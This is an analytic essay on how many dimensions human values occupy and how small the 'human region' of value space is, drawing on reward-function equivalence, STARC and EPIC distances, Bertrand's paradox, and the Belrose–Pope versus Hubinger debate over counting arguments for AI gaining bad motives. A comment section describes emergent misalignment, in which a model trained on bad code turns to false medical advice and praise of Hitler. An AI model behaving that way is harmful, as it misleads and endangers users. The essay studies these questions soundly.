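Suppose an agent will get water, tea or coffee. A utility function assigns a number to each drink, so the space of utility functions has three dimensions. But different utility functions can represent the same preferences. Ada assigns 10 to water, 16 to tea and 18 to coffee. If we add 100 to every number, or double them all, she still makes the same choices, including choices between gambles. The only changes that always preserve these choices are adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number, or doing both.

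We can therefore put every utility function into a standard form. First we subtract the number for water from all three, which turns Ada's list into (0, 6, 8). Then we divide by the length of the list, √(6² + 8²) = 10, and get (0, 0.6, 0.8). Anyone with the same preferences as Ada ends up with the same list. The last two numbers always have squares that add up to 1, so they are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and a single number, the angle, is enough to locate it. Preferences over three outcomes thus form a one-dimensional space. Only an agent who is indifferent between all three drinks has no place on the circle, since all its numbers become zero at the first step.

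The angle contains more information than a ranking of the drinks. Ben's utilities are 0, 1 and 4, so he ranks the drinks as Ada does, but they are at different points on the circle. Suppose each can have either tea or a coin toss between coffee and water. Ada takes the tea, which is worth 0.6 to her against 0.4 for the toss, while Ben takes the toss, which is worth 2 to him against 1 for the tea.

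With a fourth drink, three numbers remain after the subtraction. Dividing by the length then puts each agent on the surface of an ordinary ball, where two numbers give the position, like latitude and longitude on a globe. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe the general case. For n outcomes, the subtraction removes one dimension and the division removes another, which leaves a sphere of dimension

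\[
n - 1 - 1 = n - 2 .
\]

With only two outcomes the dimension is zero, and the space consists of two separate points, one for each possible favourite.

### Reward functions in a small world

Computer scientists often model an agent that acts over time with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every combination of a state, an action and a next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reward function ranks policies by the total reward they earn on average. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

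Imagine a robot in a building with 10 rooms and a choice of 4 moves in each room. Its reward function contains 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. If we treat two reward functions as the same whenever they rank all policies alike, three kinds of change make no difference:

- Redistribution: a move from the hall may take the robot to the kitchen or the study. We can raise the reward for arriving in the kitchen and lower the reward for arriving in the study, so long as the average reward for that move stays the same. Each of the 40 pairs of room and move has 10 numbers, of which only the average matters. This removes 40 × 9 = 360 dimensions.
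- Potential shaping: we give each room s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(next room) − Φ(current room) to the reward for every step. This removes 10 dimensions, one for each room.
- Scaling: we multiply every reward by the same positive number. This removes 1 dimension.

The result is

\[
400 - 360 - 10 - 1 = 29 .
\]

Potential shaping is the least obvious of these. Suppose the robot passes through the rooms s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra reward, with each step discounted, adds up to

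\[
\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)+\gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr)+\gamma^2\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr)+\dots=-\Phi(s_0).
\]

Everything cancels except the potential of the first room, which doesn't depend on what the robot does. Ng, Harada and Russell studied this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) because engineers often add small rewards to help a program learn faster, and some of these rewards backfire. A robot that earns a bonus whenever it enters the kitchen may learn to walk in and out all day. If the bonus comes from a potential, the robot loses on the way out exactly what it gained on the way in, once we discount the later step.

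Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping and scaling never change which policy is best, and that any other change may do so unless we assume something more about the decision process. The count of 29 relies on the further assumption that the probabilities of moving between rooms are fixed, which makes redistribution harmless. For this case, and assuming that the agent can reach every state, Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of potential shaping, scaling and redistribution turns one into the other.

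The 10 and the 360 dimensions don't overlap, so we haven't removed any dimension twice. A change that was both a shaping and a redistribution would have to average to zero for every move, so Φ(s) would equal γ times the average potential of the next room. Unless all the potentials are zero, this fails for the room whose potential is furthest from zero. The average can't be further from zero than that room's potential, and multiplying it by γ, which is less than 1, brings it closer.

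*STARC*'s geometry gives the same number in a second way, using a result from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In each room, a policy assigns probabilities to four moves. These must add up to 1, so only three are free, and ten rooms give 30 free numbers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the frequencies with which policies make each step lie in a space with exactly 30 dimensions. A policy's average total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so only 30 dimensions of the reward function can affect how policies are ranked. Scaling the reward function doesn't change the ranking, which removes one more dimension and leaves 29.

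The robot and drinks examples follow the same principle. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat an agent's whole history as one outcome and its total reward as the utility. They show that shifting and rescaling this utility corresponds to scaling the rewards and applying a potential that is the same in every starting state.

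The count still depends heavily on when we treat two reward functions as the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can leave an agent's preferences unchanged in one environment but change them almost without limit in another with different transition probabilities. If a value system should settle the robot's preferences in every ten-room building, we must therefore keep those 360 dimensions and remove only those due to shaping and scaling. At the other extreme, we might care only about which moves are best. One or more of the four moves can be best in each room, which gives 15 possibilities per room and 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, value systems in total. These form a finite set of separate points, which has dimension zero.

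| What two reward functions must share to count as one value system | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Every number | 400 |
| The ranking of policies, whatever the probabilities of moving between rooms | 389 |
| The ranking of policies in one known building | 29 |
| The best moves in one known building | 0 |

Redundant dimensions also distort the distances between value systems. A reward function and a million times that function can be very far apart as lists of numbers, although they rank every policy alike. The distance is small between a tiny reward function and its negative, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues convert both functions to a standard form before measuring the distance. In one version, the distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. They prove that such a distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent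 could lose in the worst case by pursuing one reward function when it should have pursued the other.

### Finer outcomes and more dimensions

The mathematics doesn't determine how finely to divide outcomes, so we can enlarge the space of preferences by drawing more distinctions. If we distinguish drinks poured in an even-numbered second from drinks poured in an odd-numbered one, three outcomes become six, and the space grows from one dimension to four. With a million outcomes, it has 999,998 dimensions.

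This works for human values too. Suppose we divide the drinks into sweetened and unsweetened ones instead. People differ in whether they like sugar in tea and, separately, in whether they like it in coffee, so human preferences could now vary in all four dimensions. We could also distinguish drinks by the brand of tea, the colour of the cup and the music in the café. Each distinction that matters to some people and not to others can add a direction in which human values vary.

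The comparison in the dimension claim therefore depends on which distinctions we draw. If we split the outcomes by even and odd seconds, and nobody cares about the difference, human preferences still vary in only one of four dimensions. If we split them by sugar instead, preferences may vary in all four. Either way, we learn nothing about human nature beyond what we assumed when we listed the outcomes.

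A defender could reply that physics gives us a list that nobody chose, if we treat every arrangement of particles as a separate outcome. People are indifferent to almost all the differences between these arrangements, such as which of two oxygen molecules is nearer the window, so human values would vary in only a tiny share of the available directions. I think this is the best version of the dimension claim, and it is probably true. But it doesn't show that human values are unusually close together, because it would be just as true of dogs, or of a population of paperclip maximisers that disagreed only about the ideal size of a paperclip.

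### Ambient, intrinsic and effective dimension

The word "dimension" can refer to several different counts. The ambient dimension is how many independent numbers we need to describe any point in the whole space. The intrinsic dimension is how many we need to describe a point within a given subset of that space. For example, we generally need three numbers to describe a train's position (latitude, longitude and height), but if we know which railway line it is on, we need only its distance from the terminus. The line has intrinsic dimension 1 in a space of ambient dimension 3.

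A railway line is one-dimensional but can wind through a whole country. Similarly, human values could have a low intrinsic dimension and still spread widely through the value space, so two people's values could be far apart.

In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) force a learning program's internal features through a fixed, narrow projection, because the structure that matters for a task may need far fewer dimensions than the program's network provides. By "value" they mean the reward a program can expect, so their work doesn't bear on how many dimensions human values have.

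Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of the human region is zero, because there are finitely many people and any finite set of points has dimension zero. Anyone who gives it a higher dimension must be describing a smooth surface that also includes value systems people could have had. Researchers who work with actual samples usually need the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions that account for most of the variation.

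One common formula for it uses the variances λ of the sample along uncorrelated directions:

\[
\frac{\left(\sum \lambda\right)^2}{\sum \lambda^2} .
\]

Suppose that people's scores vary along three such directions, with variances 8, 1 and 1. The effective dimension is then

\[
\frac{(8+1+1)^2}{8^2+1^2+1^2} = \frac{100}{66} \approx 1.5 .
\]

The formula gives 3 if the three variances are equal and 1 if all the variation lies along one direction. A result of 1.5 therefore means the sample is a little more than one-dimensional.

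Another common method counts how many directions it takes to cover 95% of the variance. It gives 3 for the same data, because the first two directions cover only 90%. The effective dimension also depends on the units of the scores. If the researchers tripled the scale of the second score, its variance would rise from 1 to 9, and the effective dimension would be about 2.2. The effective dimension also describes only the sample. A sample of people can't reveal directions in which no person varies, so even a very low figure for humans doesn't show how much other minds vary.

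### Similar agents with complicated values

Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify one value system in a stated language, whereas the dimension of a population measures how its members differ from one another. If every member had the same complex value system, the description length would be large but the dimension would be zero.

Suppose a million robots all have the same one-gigabyte file, which records in detail what they care about, and differ only in the setting of a single dial that makes some of them value safety a little more than others. Their values vary in one dimension, but if the file can't be compressed, describing any one robot's values to someone who doesn't have the file takes about eight billion bits.

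A thousand robots could each want as much as possible of a different substance and nothing else. Given a numbered list of the substances, ten bits would be enough to specify any one robot's values, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But the robots' values would vary in 999 dimensions, because no robot's utility function is a weighted sum of the others'.

Yudkowsky's argument from sexual reproduction is about how much people vary. If he is right that people share nearly all their complex psychological machinery, they resemble the robots with the dial, but their values could still be extremely complicated. Finding that human values are complicated would not show whether different people's values are close together.

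A question from a reader of *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 1*, an online talk about AI alignment, shows how easily the two are confused. The reader notes that the genome is small, so whatever generates human values, apart from what people learn from their surroundings, can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a crude face detector. The reader asks whether this contradicts the thesis that human values are complex. It need not, because the argument leaves out learning, and a small set of innate drives could still lead to very complicated values in a person who grows up in a complicated world. The size of the genome limits only the innate part of the description, and we can't infer from it how much people differ.

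### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values must have few dimensions in some sense if machines are to learn them. It suggests that evolution passed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that tiny genetic changes could adjust behaviour locally. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a good sign, because we'd expect it when a lot of information passes through a narrow channel and some is lost. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

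In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) consider a program that watches an expert, such as a driver, and tries to do as well. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The program doesn't know the weights. It estimates how much of each feature the expert's driving produces, counting later moments less, and then looks for a policy that produces nearly the same amounts. If the amounts match, so does the reward, whatever the weights are.

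Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program falls short of the expert by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

\[
m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta} .
\]

The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, and compares 10 features with 1,000. For 10 features and γ = 0.9, the fraction is 20/0.01² = 200,000 and the logarithm is ln 400 ≈ 5.99, so m is about 1.2 million. The other cases work in the same way:

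| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (a horizon of about 10 steps) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps) | 120 million | 21.2 billion |

These figures agree with the post's statements that complex values would take at least 20 billion samples to learn and that a bottleneck would cut the number by a factor of about 200 (the exact factor is 177). The post concludes that we are doomed if we need 20 billion samples, but that learning simpler values may be feasible.

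But the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and the post treats that number as necessary. Fewer may be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, and their performance graph stops at 100,000 demonstrations. With the post's values for ε and δ, the formula gives about a billion for that case.

In the post, ε = 0.1 is also treated as a tolerance of 10% regret, but in the theorem ε is an absolute loss of discounted reward. When γ is 0.99 and the reward is 1 at every step, the total discounted reward is 100, so a loss of 0.1 is 0.1% of the total. If we allow a loss of 10% instead, ε becomes 10, and the number of demonstrations falls from 21.2 billion to about 2.1 million.

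Even the factor of 177 comes mostly from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng control the combined error over all k features, which is where the k in front of the logarithm comes from. But they also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the loss of reward can never exceed the largest error in any single feature. It is therefore enough to estimate each feature to within ε/2 and then choose the policy whose largest mismatch with the estimates is smallest. The expert's own policy would have a mismatch of at most ε/2, so the chosen policy is no worse, and the two errors together come to at most ε. Each feature's total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a standard inequality for averages, due to Hoeffding, gives a sufficient number of

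\[
m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta} .
\]

The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm, so going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 1.8. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum total, about 1,200 demonstrations are enough for 10 features and about 2,100 for 1,000.

The idea that richer values take more data to learn may still be right for the harder task of finding a reward function. Abbeel and Ng stress that their program may match the expert without recovering the true reward function. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) prove that the number of samples needed to find a reward function that generates the right policy must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states. This supports the post's idea for a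 program that has to work out the reward of every state, but it doesn't support the figure of 20 billion.

As a test, the post proposes asking people to compare pairs of options that involve their values, then using the answers to predict further ones. If values have k dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons, up to a constant factor. For k = 10, the two expressions give 23 and 100, but the post predicts that improvement will level off at around 150 comparisons. The forecast therefore relies on a constant that the post doesn't state, and it would be hard to treat levelling off at 50 or 500 as evidence against it.

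### Whether one direction makes goodness simple

A more basic limitation is that the formula assumes the features are already known. It counts the weights an observer has to learn but leaves out the work of defining features such as collision or kindness. A discussion in the comments on the post is about this limitation.

One commenter cited work on emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are low-dimensional. In these experiments, a language model that learns to write bad code may also start to give false medical advice and praise Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's residual stream often control this change. The residual stream is the long list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. The commenter inferred that the model's understanding of morality depends on a very small subspace.

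Another commenter replied that this doesn't make goodness simple. A model probably also has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number, because the number is useful only to a mind that already has the concept. The direction for goodness similarly represents the model's rating of how good something is, and relies on a concept of goodness stored elsewhere in the model.

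The first commenter conceded that the original remark had been "a bit glib" and agreed that the model's conception of goodness presumably lies in the weights that the direction activates. The commenter's first new point was that this conception can't be enormous, because a model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes, which must also hold everything else the model has learned. That limits the description length of the model's version of goodness to 64 billion bits, which still allows goodness to be very complicated.

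The second point concerned a hypothetical analysis in which we list possible actions, score each for how good people think it is, and look for the main factors behind the scores. The commenter guessed that fewer than ten factors would explain a very large share of the variance, with a general factor of goodness first and subtler, partly opposing ideas of goodness after it. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer the elephant objection, because a few factors might account for most differences between actions even though each factor would take a book to explain. Someone else in the thread conceded nearly the same thing, that the description length of each dimension can be high, "but not arbitrarily high".

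The share of variance a factor explains also depends on which actions are on the list. Suppose one factor matters only for actions that come up once in a million cases, such as releasing a dangerous virus. It would explain almost none of the variance in a list of everyday actions, and an analysis that kept the top ten factors would probably drop it. But a person who ignored that factor would not share our values in any sense we'd accept.

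Another comment questioned whether the genetic bottleneck explains anything. The commenter argued that any effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simple solutions, so human values would tend somewhat towards simplicity even without a bottleneck. The commenter added that a short description of the brain's innate rewards does not guarantee a short description of the values a person learns from them, because those values also depend on a lifetime of detailed experience. The commenter thought that human values are not particularly simple, but not large enough to use up all the brain's spare capacity.

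That commenter added that the length of the description depends on computing power. With unlimited computation, a few bits might be enough to specify human values, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both the brain's rewards and everything people learn from. A recipient could in principle simulate the universe and find human values in the simulation. A recipient with realistic limits would need a much longer description, so a claim about how complex human values are should state how much computation the recipient may use as well as the language of the description.

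## What it means to call the human region small

The two best-known images of the human region describe different kinds of smallness. Bostrom's "tight cluster" implies that human value systems are close together, and testing that requires a distance, a rule for how far apart two value systems are. Yudkowsky's dot implies that humans fill little of the space. Counting the space's dimensions doesn't tell us how much they fill; for that we need a measure, a rule for how much of the space a region takes up. Either claim can be true without the other. A region can be small but spread out, like the Maldives, which have less land than Greater London but stretch over some 800 kilometres of ocean.

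### Size depends on the description

A measure gives every region a size, and the sizes of regions that don't overlap add up. Length, area and volume are examples. A probability distribution is a measure that gives the whole space a size of 1.

To say that human values fill a small share of a space, we need the space to have a finite size. Measured by ordinary volume, the space of all utility functions is infinite, because each outcome can receive any number. Every bounded region then has a share of zero, whether it contains only human values or also those of a billion alien species. We can avoid this by limiting the numbers, by scaling every utility function to the same length as we did with the three drinks, or by choosing a probability distribution that gives extreme numbers little weight.

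We still have to decide which numbers describe an agent, because the choice changes how much of the space humans fill. Suppose agents differ only in the weight w, between 0 and 1, that they give to a stranger's welfare compared with their own, and that humans have weights from 0 to 0.1. If equal intervals of w count as equal in size, humans fill 10% of the space. But we could describe the same agents, with the same preferences, by the square root of w. Humans would then range from 0 to 0.316 and fill 32% of the space. If we used the square of w, they would fill 1%.

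A less natural measure can make the human region almost any size. We could put 99% of the probability inside the region and spread the other 1% over everything else, or do the reverse. Calling the region small is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason to prefer one measure over the others.

### What high dimension does by itself

Suppose a value space has 100 axes, and each records how much an agent cares about one thing, from 0 for the least possible to 1 for the most. Suppose also that humans range from 0 to 0.9 on every axis. On any single question, we'd say that humans are nearly as varied as minds could be. Yet the box that contains them has a volume of

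\[
0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027,
\]

or about 0.003% of the space. To fill even half of it, humans would have to cover 99.3% of every axis.

Points in this tiny box can still be far apart. The box is a copy of the whole space at nine-tenths scale, so two points chosen at random from it are on average 90% as far apart as two chosen at random from the whole space.

In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually close to right angles. We can compare two value systems by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. If one agent's direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other agent's direction, written as a vector of length 1. When that second direction is chosen at random in d dimensions, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so each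 square is 1/d on average and the cosine's typical size is 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.4 degrees.

| Dimensions | Share filled by a box covering 90% of each axis | Typical cosine between two random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ of one whole | 0.01 |

In a space with many dimensions, nearly any bounded cluster is small by volume. A region containing the values of every animal on Earth could easily be tiny, and so could one containing only the values of crabs. A finding that human values fill a minute share of a 10,000-dimensional space would therefore mainly reflect the number of dimensions.

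Humans can also easily count as unusually close. Suppose the cosine between two typical people's utilities is 0.2 in 10,000 dimensions. That is 20 times the typical figure for random minds, so people would form a conspicuous cluster. But the angle between the two is 78 degrees. If their utilities follow bell curves, they will agree on which of two random outcomes is better only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for people whose utilities are unrelated. Bostrom's remark that Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill are very similar relative to all possible minds could be true in this sense even if they disagreed about nearly everything.

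In high dimensions, two random minds are about as far from each other as either is from us. A flat map is also misleading here because it makes the other minds look close together and far from the human dot.

### Distances between reward functions

Computer scientists have built distances for reward functions because they want to know how badly an agent would do if it learned slightly the wrong one. STARC, whose standard form and bounds on an agent's losses came up earlier, improves on an older distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). As Skalse and colleagues describe it, EPIC replaces each reward function with a standard version so that potential shaping makes no difference. It then draws states and actions from distributions that the researcher has chosen, and finds the correlation ρ between the rewards that the two functions assign. The distance is

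\[
\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} ,
\]

which is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for perfect opposition.

EPIC doesn't measure how strongly an agent wants things overall, since doubling every reward leaves the correlation unchanged. It also doesn't account for which steps are possible in the agent's environment. Two reward functions that differ only in how much they reward a robot for walking through a wall can be some distance apart under EPIC, although they rank everything the robot can actually do in the same way.

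STARC corrects for this and gives a distance of zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment. It therefore leaves out any difference that cannot show up in that environment. A miser and a philanthropist who are otherwise alike would be at distance zero if each lived alone on a desert island, because neither could give anything away. The distance would be greater than zero if other people lived there too. Anyone who claims that humans are close together in this sense therefore has to state the range of situations the claim covers.

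The measured distance also depends on how it is calculated. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and tested how well 223 candidate distances predicted the loss from pursuing the wrong function. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. When they kept EPIC's standard form but changed how they scaled the functions and measured the final gap, the correlation fell as low as 0.052. In a simulation of a robot arm, a reward function and a reshaped copy of it should have been at distance 0, but sampling noise put them about 0.9 apart. The opposite reward function came out at 1.7, so the distances were in the right order despite being the wrong size.

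Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances that bound an agent's worst-case loss from both above and below agree up to constant factors. This makes claims about closeness somewhat robust to the choice of distance, but volume is much less stable. If one such distance is always between one and two times another, switching between them could change the volume of a region in the 29-dimensional space of the robot with ten rooms by a factor of up to 2²⁹, or about 537 million.

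### Bertrand's chords

People often infer probability from size using the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. If human-like value systems are a millionth of the possible ones, the principle seems to imply that an unknown mind has a one-in-a-million chance of having human-like values.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found a problem with this. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line from one point of the circle to another. What is the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Each side is at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer if it passes closer to the centre than that. There are at least three ways to choose it:

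- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first. The chance is 1/3.
- Choose a random distance from the centre, between 0 and 1, and draw the chord at that distance. It is longer if the distance is less than 1/2, so the chance is 1/2.
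- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. It is longer if the point lies within a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

Each method treats all possibilities equally, but the methods differ in what they count as a possibility. Value spaces have the same problem. We could give equal probability to all utility functions up to some limit, all computer programs of a certain length, all settings of a neural network's connection strengths, or all patterns of behaviour. We could even divide minds into the human-like and the rest, and give each group 50%.

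Bertrand's paradox disappears once we know how the chord was drawn. Real minds also come from definite processes, so there may be a correct probability that a given process produces human-like values. But we find that probability by studying the process, and the number of possible minds matters only to the extent that this study shows it does.

### The argument that networks should always overfit

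Belrose and Pope (2024) make this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, using an example from machine learning. They are responding to an argument, discussed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that training will probably give an AI bad motives because more bad motives than good ones are compatible with success in training. They reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general.

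A network overfits when it does well on the examples it trained on but badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope consider a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

\[
19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828} .
\]

About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 examples right. A typical one answers the remaining pairs at random and gets only about 5,000 of them right. The share that gets more than half of them right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. But networks trained on this problem do learn to add numbers they haven't seen, so training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the examples.

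Neural networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on new examples and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. These networks were often close to good ones in the space of connection strengths, yet ordinary training led instead to networks with 98.5% accuracy on new examples. Wider networks usually generalise better, even though they can represent more bad solutions.

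This is a strong objection to inferring a low probability from a small count, but not to the claim about size. The correct ways to add are a minute share of all the functions that fit the examples, yet training still finds them.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the reasoning to the creationist argument that proteins can't have evolved because working ones are so rare among possible ones. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random. For example, the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. Gyges adds that Yudkowsky's map is misleading even as a picture of size, because it shows human minds as a dot but gives about half the diagram to the minds that people have a reasonable chance of creating, which should also be a dot by the same standard.

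Belrose has also challenged people who call mind space enormously broad to explain how they established a non-arbitrary measure on it. They could weight values by how likely actual training is to produce them. That measure isn't arbitrary, but under it the human region would be small only if training rarely produced human-like values. The size claim would therefore become the prediction claim, which nobody could establish by thinking about the space of possible minds.

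### Restaurants, lines and spare bits

Carlsmith replied that some reasoning from numbers is sensible even without a precise principle behind it. If a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob ate out on Saturday, we should think it quite likely that he had Chinese food if we know nothing about his tastes. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. We would have guessed wrong about his leisure by counting venues, but this doesn't seem a reason to stop expecting Chinese food. Carlsmith agrees that real evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any such count.

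The restaurant example works partly because a city can't support 1,000 Chinese restaurants unless many people eat in them. A long list of possible goals isn't similar evidence of demand, since it would be just as long if no mind had ever had any of them. Carlsmith's other example is harder to dismiss. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, we shouldn't start out thinking that it is probably Mortimer Snodgrass. But this example also depends on already knowing that people are the right things to count.

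Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thinks that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Imagine a program that has to fit some points on a straight line. There seems to be one way to learn the line and a huge number of ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But there are also a huge number of programs that draw the line, because we can add comments or other useless bits to the shortest one. Suppose that programs are 1,000 bits long, that drawing the line takes 100 bits, and that memorising the points takes 600. Then 900 bits are free in one case and 400 in the other, so line-drawing programs outnumber memorising ones by

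\[
\frac{2^{900}}{2^{400}} = 2^{500} .
\]

If we count programs instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise, as they do. Hubinger concludes that the parody fails and that a careful counting argument may still work.

Belrose answered that neural networks aren't random programs, and that a method which favours short programs this heavily isn't indifferent between possibilities. Hubinger would accept counting the settings of a real network's connection strengths, but agrees that nobody understands them well enough to do it properly. Both sides therefore reject counting functions. This matters for the size claim because a utility function is itself a function, from outcomes to numbers. If counting functions is a bad way to predict what a network learns about addition, counting utility functions probably doesn't predict which values it learns.

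### Weighting goals by simplicity

Hubinger's count leads to a simplicity prior, which gives a description of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. We can think of it as the chance of producing the description by tossing a coin for each bit. A goal that needs 100 more bits than another gets

\[
2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}
\]

times the weight. If counting the grains of sand on Boracay takes 100 bits less to describe than human values do, the prior treats it as more likely by a factor of about a thousand billion billion billion.

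A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting goals is equivalent to weighting them by simplicity. A program containing "the goal is helpfulness" needs bits to encode the last word. A program containing only "the goal is" can be shorter, and will take whatever random bits come next in memory as its goal. Most of these would name something other than helpfulness. Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 0.6.

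The simplicity prior also makes the human region small for a new reason. The region's size now depends mostly on how many bits it takes to describe what people's values have in common, whereas in the box with 100 axes it depended only on how much those values varied. If all human value systems shared an intricate core and differed only slightly, the region would be small because the core was intricate. Any other species with equally intricate values would have an equally small share, while a population of paperclip maximisers might have a large one.

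These weights depend on the language. Suppose that in one language a paperclip goal takes 50 bits and human values take 150, so human values have 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the paperclip goal. In another language, with built-in terms for human concerns, the paperclip goal might take 60 bits and human values 40, so human values would have 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight.

This effect has a mathematical limit. If a c-bit program translates one language into the other, no description needs to be more than c bits longer in the second language than in the first. This limit is very useful when descriptions can grow indefinitely, because c stays the same. But human values are one fixed thing to describe, and even a very short translating program would be a few hundred bits long, so the limit allows their weight to change by a factor far larger than 2¹⁰⁰.

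Belrose and Pope make a related criticism. If a language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, a short description implies a high probability only because we built the probabilities into the language. Otherwise, we have to show that neural networks favour what is short in that language. Another possible correction is to penalise programs for running time as well as length. This could matter a great deal because the description length of human values depends so much on computing power.

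### Small under almost any reasonable measure

Some defenders of the size claim accept that no measure is uniquely correct, but argue that the choice makes little difference. In an online discussion of Bertrand's paradox in May 2026, one commenter said that we might spread our uncertainty over many different spaces, and that minds that value human happiness make up a large share of almost none of them. The post's author replied that this was another counting argument with the same weakness, since counting measures requires a measure just as counting minds does.

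The commenter then gave the example of all possible settings of the connection strengths in an enormous neural network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly to humans. Making friendliness likely would require adding a lot of very specific information to the probabilities assigned to the settings.

This last remark is more than a count of measures, because a standard result about simplicity priors gives it a precise form. Suppose that a simplicity prior gives the human region a share s, and that a program of k bits can compute some other measure. The simplicity prior is a mixture that includes every such measure with a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ or more. The other measure can therefore give the region a share of at most about

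\[
2^{k} \times s .
\]

If s is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a measure that gives human value systems half of the space takes 999 bits to describe, give or take a constant that depends on the description language. A short, general rule for spreading probability over value systems will therefore give human ones a tiny share.

Another defender earlier compared this to guessing the map of a distant planet. We know almost nothing about the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy, but we can be very confident that its map doesn't look like Earth's. The outlines of our continents contain a great deal of detail that no simple rule for drawing planets would reproduce.

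Human-like values can still be likely under this result if the process that makes a mind contains a lot of information about humans. The distant planet has no connection to the Earth that would supply this information, but a program that computes the outcome of training on a library of human writing has to include the library, so k could be many billions of bits.

The post's author made a similar point with legs. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Intelligent animals with legs are still common, because evolution readily produces legs, which are useful to animals that have to move around. The author didn't claim to know whether training favours friendliness as evolution favours legs, only that we can't tell from the size of the fraction. I would add that the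 example supports the commenter's claim about size, since legged animals do have a tiny share of the possible sequences.

### Desires drawn at random

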